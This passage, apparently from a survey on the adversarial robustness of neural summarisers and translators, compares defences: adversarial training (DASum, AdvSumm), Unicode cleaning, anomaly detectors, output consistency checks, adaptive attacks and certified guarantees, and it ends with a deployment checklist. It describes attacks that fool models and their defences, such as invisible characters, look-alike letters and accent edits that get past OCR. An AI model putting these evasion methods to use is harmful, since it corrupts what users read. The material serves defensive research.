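| Any word, half | 55.55 | 24.9% |
| Any word, all | 53.39 | 25.7% |

Training on misspellings reduced the damage from attacks by about a third, with almost no loss in ordinary translation quality, and took less than twice as long as normal training. Training on unrestricted edits made the model slightly more vulnerable. The attacked model was an LSTM with a vocabulary of whole words, in which every unknown misspelling becomes the same symbol. The model may mainly have learned to translate around that symbol, so the result may not hold for BART, which uses word pieces.

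Chen and colleagues use SummAttacker's edits to train a summariser called DASum. Their "dual augmentation" also alters the decoder. The method averages the embeddings of likely output tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the averages through the decoder. At a randomly chosen layer, it mixes the resulting vectors with those for the correct tokens. A divergence loss keeps the outputs for the original and altered versions close.

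Under SummAttacker, DASum scored 38.15 ROUGE-1 on Gigaword, compared with 35.23 for BART and 36.55 for the best other method. On CNN/DailyMail, DASum scored 42.17, BART 36.45 and the best other method 37.49. Without the attacked examples in training, DASum's Gigaword score fell to 36.71, so those examples account for about half of its lead over BART. Without the decoder augmentation, the score fell to 37.36.

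Chen and colleagues report that DASum also did better on unedited text and that its performance dropped least when they replaced words with real typing errors. They had added such errors to its training data too, so both robustness tests resemble what the model was trained on.

A summariser that learns to undo changes of wording may also ignore differences that matter. In one of DASum's successes, SummAttacker changed "wildfire" to "bonfire" in the article, but DASum still wrote "wildfire". This matches the reference but not the article the model received.

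### Perturbing the encoder's output

*AdvSumm* uses adversarial training to reduce bias. It adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient to the encoder's output, then trains the model to produce the same reference summary.

The main test changed people's names in biographical articles and counted how often the summary gave a different nationality from the article. BART's rate fell from 5.61% to 1.76% overall, and from 13.41% to 4.42% for Asian nationalities, but its ROUGE-1 score on XSum also fell, from 43.45 to 40.02. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, improved only from 0.76% to 0.72% and lost 2.1 ROUGE points.

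A second test measured the total emotional intensity of the words in summaries of political news. Flan-T5's total fell from 3.26 to 0.84, and its ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.81 to 41.07. Because the measure is a sum, a shorter summary can score better without being more neutral.

A name change is an input edit, so the first test shows that BART became less sensitive to one kind of edit. But nobody searched for the most harmful names or ran an attack such as SummAttacker. Replacing a word could also move the encoder's output much further than the small changes used in training.

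### Cleaning the input

Cleaning can stop many attacks that change only how a computer stores the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, gives a useful sequence:

1. Replace look-alike letters from a table that includes Cyrillic and Greek.
2. Convert curly quotes, dashes and fractions to plain characters.
3. Separate accents from letters, delete the accents and recombine what remains.
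4. Delete Unicode's "format" characters, including zero-width characters and marks that control text direction.
5. Collapse extra spaces.

Cleaning the text takes very little computation. It worked best when the detector trained on raw text and cleaned only the inputs it received later, because cleaning the training data removed attack examples the detector could have learned from.

A translation system can't use this list unchanged. Deleting accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and the look-alike table would garble Russian. Persian also uses a zero-width character in ordinary words. A safer version would keep accents the language needs and replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

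Deleting control characters from the input would not stop two kinds of attack from *Bad Characters*. Deleting the direction marks from a reordered account number leaves the digits in the wrong order, and deleting a backspace leaves the character it should have erased. The system should reject such inputs or work out what a reader would see.

A spelling corrector could restore a misspelled "protesters" before the tokeniser breaks it into pieces. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) presents text normalisation as a lightweight, reusable defence against inserted and replaced characters. A corrector can't detect a correctly spelled replacement such as "barrister", and it may change a rare surname or drug name into a more common word. A developer should measure such miscorrections on names and technical terms, since an average quality score might not reflect them.

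A system can also flag unusual inputs, such as those with rare words or high perplexity. SummAttacker's harmful replacements tended to be rarer than the original words, so a detector might catch some of them. But TransFool and TWGA use language models to keep their edits fluent, and an attacker could add the detector's score to the search in the same way.

The main drawback of detectors is false alarms. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary documents. In every 1,000 documents, it would flag about 50 ordinary ones and usually the attacked one, so a flag should lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection.

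### Checking the output against the source

Checking the output can catch false content no matter which edit produced it. For example, a factual consistency model such as FactCC or SummaC might reject the claim that Obama supports Republican policies, because that claim isn't in the article.

Such checks also flag many ordinary summaries. In the FRSUM study, BART's average FactCC score was 80.66 on unedited CNN/DailyMail articles but 23.64 on XSum. Many of the low scores are accurate, since human annotators judged 66.7% of BART's XSum summaries incorrect. An operator who rejected every doubtful summary would have few left, so it would be better to switch to a more faithful summariser first.

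Consistency checks miss omissions, so the system needs a second check that identifies essential facts in the source, such as recalls, deaths and lawsuits, and confirms that the summary includes them.

A program can compare the numbers, names and negations in a translation with those in the source, allowing for changes of unit. This would catch 102°F becoming 22°C, but not "helps" becoming "arrests". Translating the output back and comparing it with the source could catch the second error, but this requires another model run and raises some false alarms over harmless rewording.

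Attackers can also target the checker. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes hidden-character attacks on systems that verify claims against evidence. The edits often alter the names and main verbs that matter to the claim. The checker should therefore read cleaned text, and preferably use a different model from the generator.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence trained on one attack may learn to stop only the kinds of edits that attack makes. An adaptive test checks for this by searching for new edits that work with the defence in place.

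OCR stopped most of the hidden-character attacks in *Bad Characters*. *When Vision Fails*, which shares four of its five authors with that study, searched for edits that would get past OCR. Adding five accents to a sentence lowered the average chrF score of an English-to-French translator that received its input through OCR from 60.9 to 24.2. The score of a translator that reads images directly fell from 57.9 to 24.5. People could still read the edited text, and between 93.3% and 97.9% of them retyped the sample sentences correctly.

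The paper's search pattern for deleting the accents covers 112 of the 256 combining marks the paper counts in Unicode. It covers every mark used in the attack, but an adaptive attacker could try the other 144.

Adversarial training has a similar problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that, in models that score texts rather than write them, training on HotFlip's word swaps helped against several kinds of swap but not reliably against inserted content. *Where to Defend?* (2026) tests a transformer that transmits text over a noisy channel. One training method sometimes made it perform worse under stronger attacks, apparently because training and testing used different measures of perturbation size.

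A fair test of DASum would use SummAttacker to generate new attacks against DASum's own weights, then try paraphrases, misspellings and a search that uses only the model's outputs. The output-only search is necessary because a defence can make gradients misleading while harmful edits still work. If a system has several defences, the search should run against all of them together.

### What a guarantee can cover

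No test can rule out an edit that the search missed. Some classifiers do come with a mathematical guarantee, usually from randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. *Text-CRS* (2023) gives the standard result for Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The label cannot change if the input moves by less than

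$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 1.28.

Randomized smoothing for text changes words at random and takes a vote among the model's outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions to give guarantees for a limited number of edits. Both guarantee that a class label stays the same. A generator rarely writes the same sentence for many altered inputs, so a vote among whole translations would seldom have a clear winner.

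*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives guarantees for generated text, but against changes to the training data rather than the input. One of its ideas is to check whether an attacker can push the output into a predefined harmful set, instead of requiring every token to stay the same. This could also help defend against input attacks.

For a summariser, smoothing could in principle guarantee the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the summary mentions the recall, over many altered copies of the article. It would not guarantee the wording of any one summary, and it would require many model runs. We know of no test of this on BART or T5.

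*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model is robust if no single edit can shift its output probabilities by more than a small amount. A developer would still have to show that a particular model meets this condition, which is the hard part.

### An order of work for deployment

For someone deploying a summariser or translator, we suggest starting with the cheap measures and retraining only if they leave a serious problem:

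1. List the outputs that would do real harm, such as a missing recall or a wrong dose, and who can edit the input.
2. Fix the model version and decoding settings, and record the error rate on ordinary documents. If it is already too high, change the model.
3. Add cleaning rules suited to each language. Keep the original text, and compare output quality with and without cleaning.
4. Add checks for the listed harms, and measure how many ordinary outputs they flag.
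5. Attack the complete system. Include random edits of the same size, and have people check whether each successful edit justifies the new output.
6. If harmful edits still get through, retrain on edits that people have judged to preserve the meaning. Keep at least one kind of attack out of training.
7. Repeat the search on the retrained system, and run it again whenever the model, tokeniser or cleaning rules change.
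8. Send flagged documents to someone who can read the source. For decisions where one missed fact would be costly, have that person read the source even when nothing is flagged.
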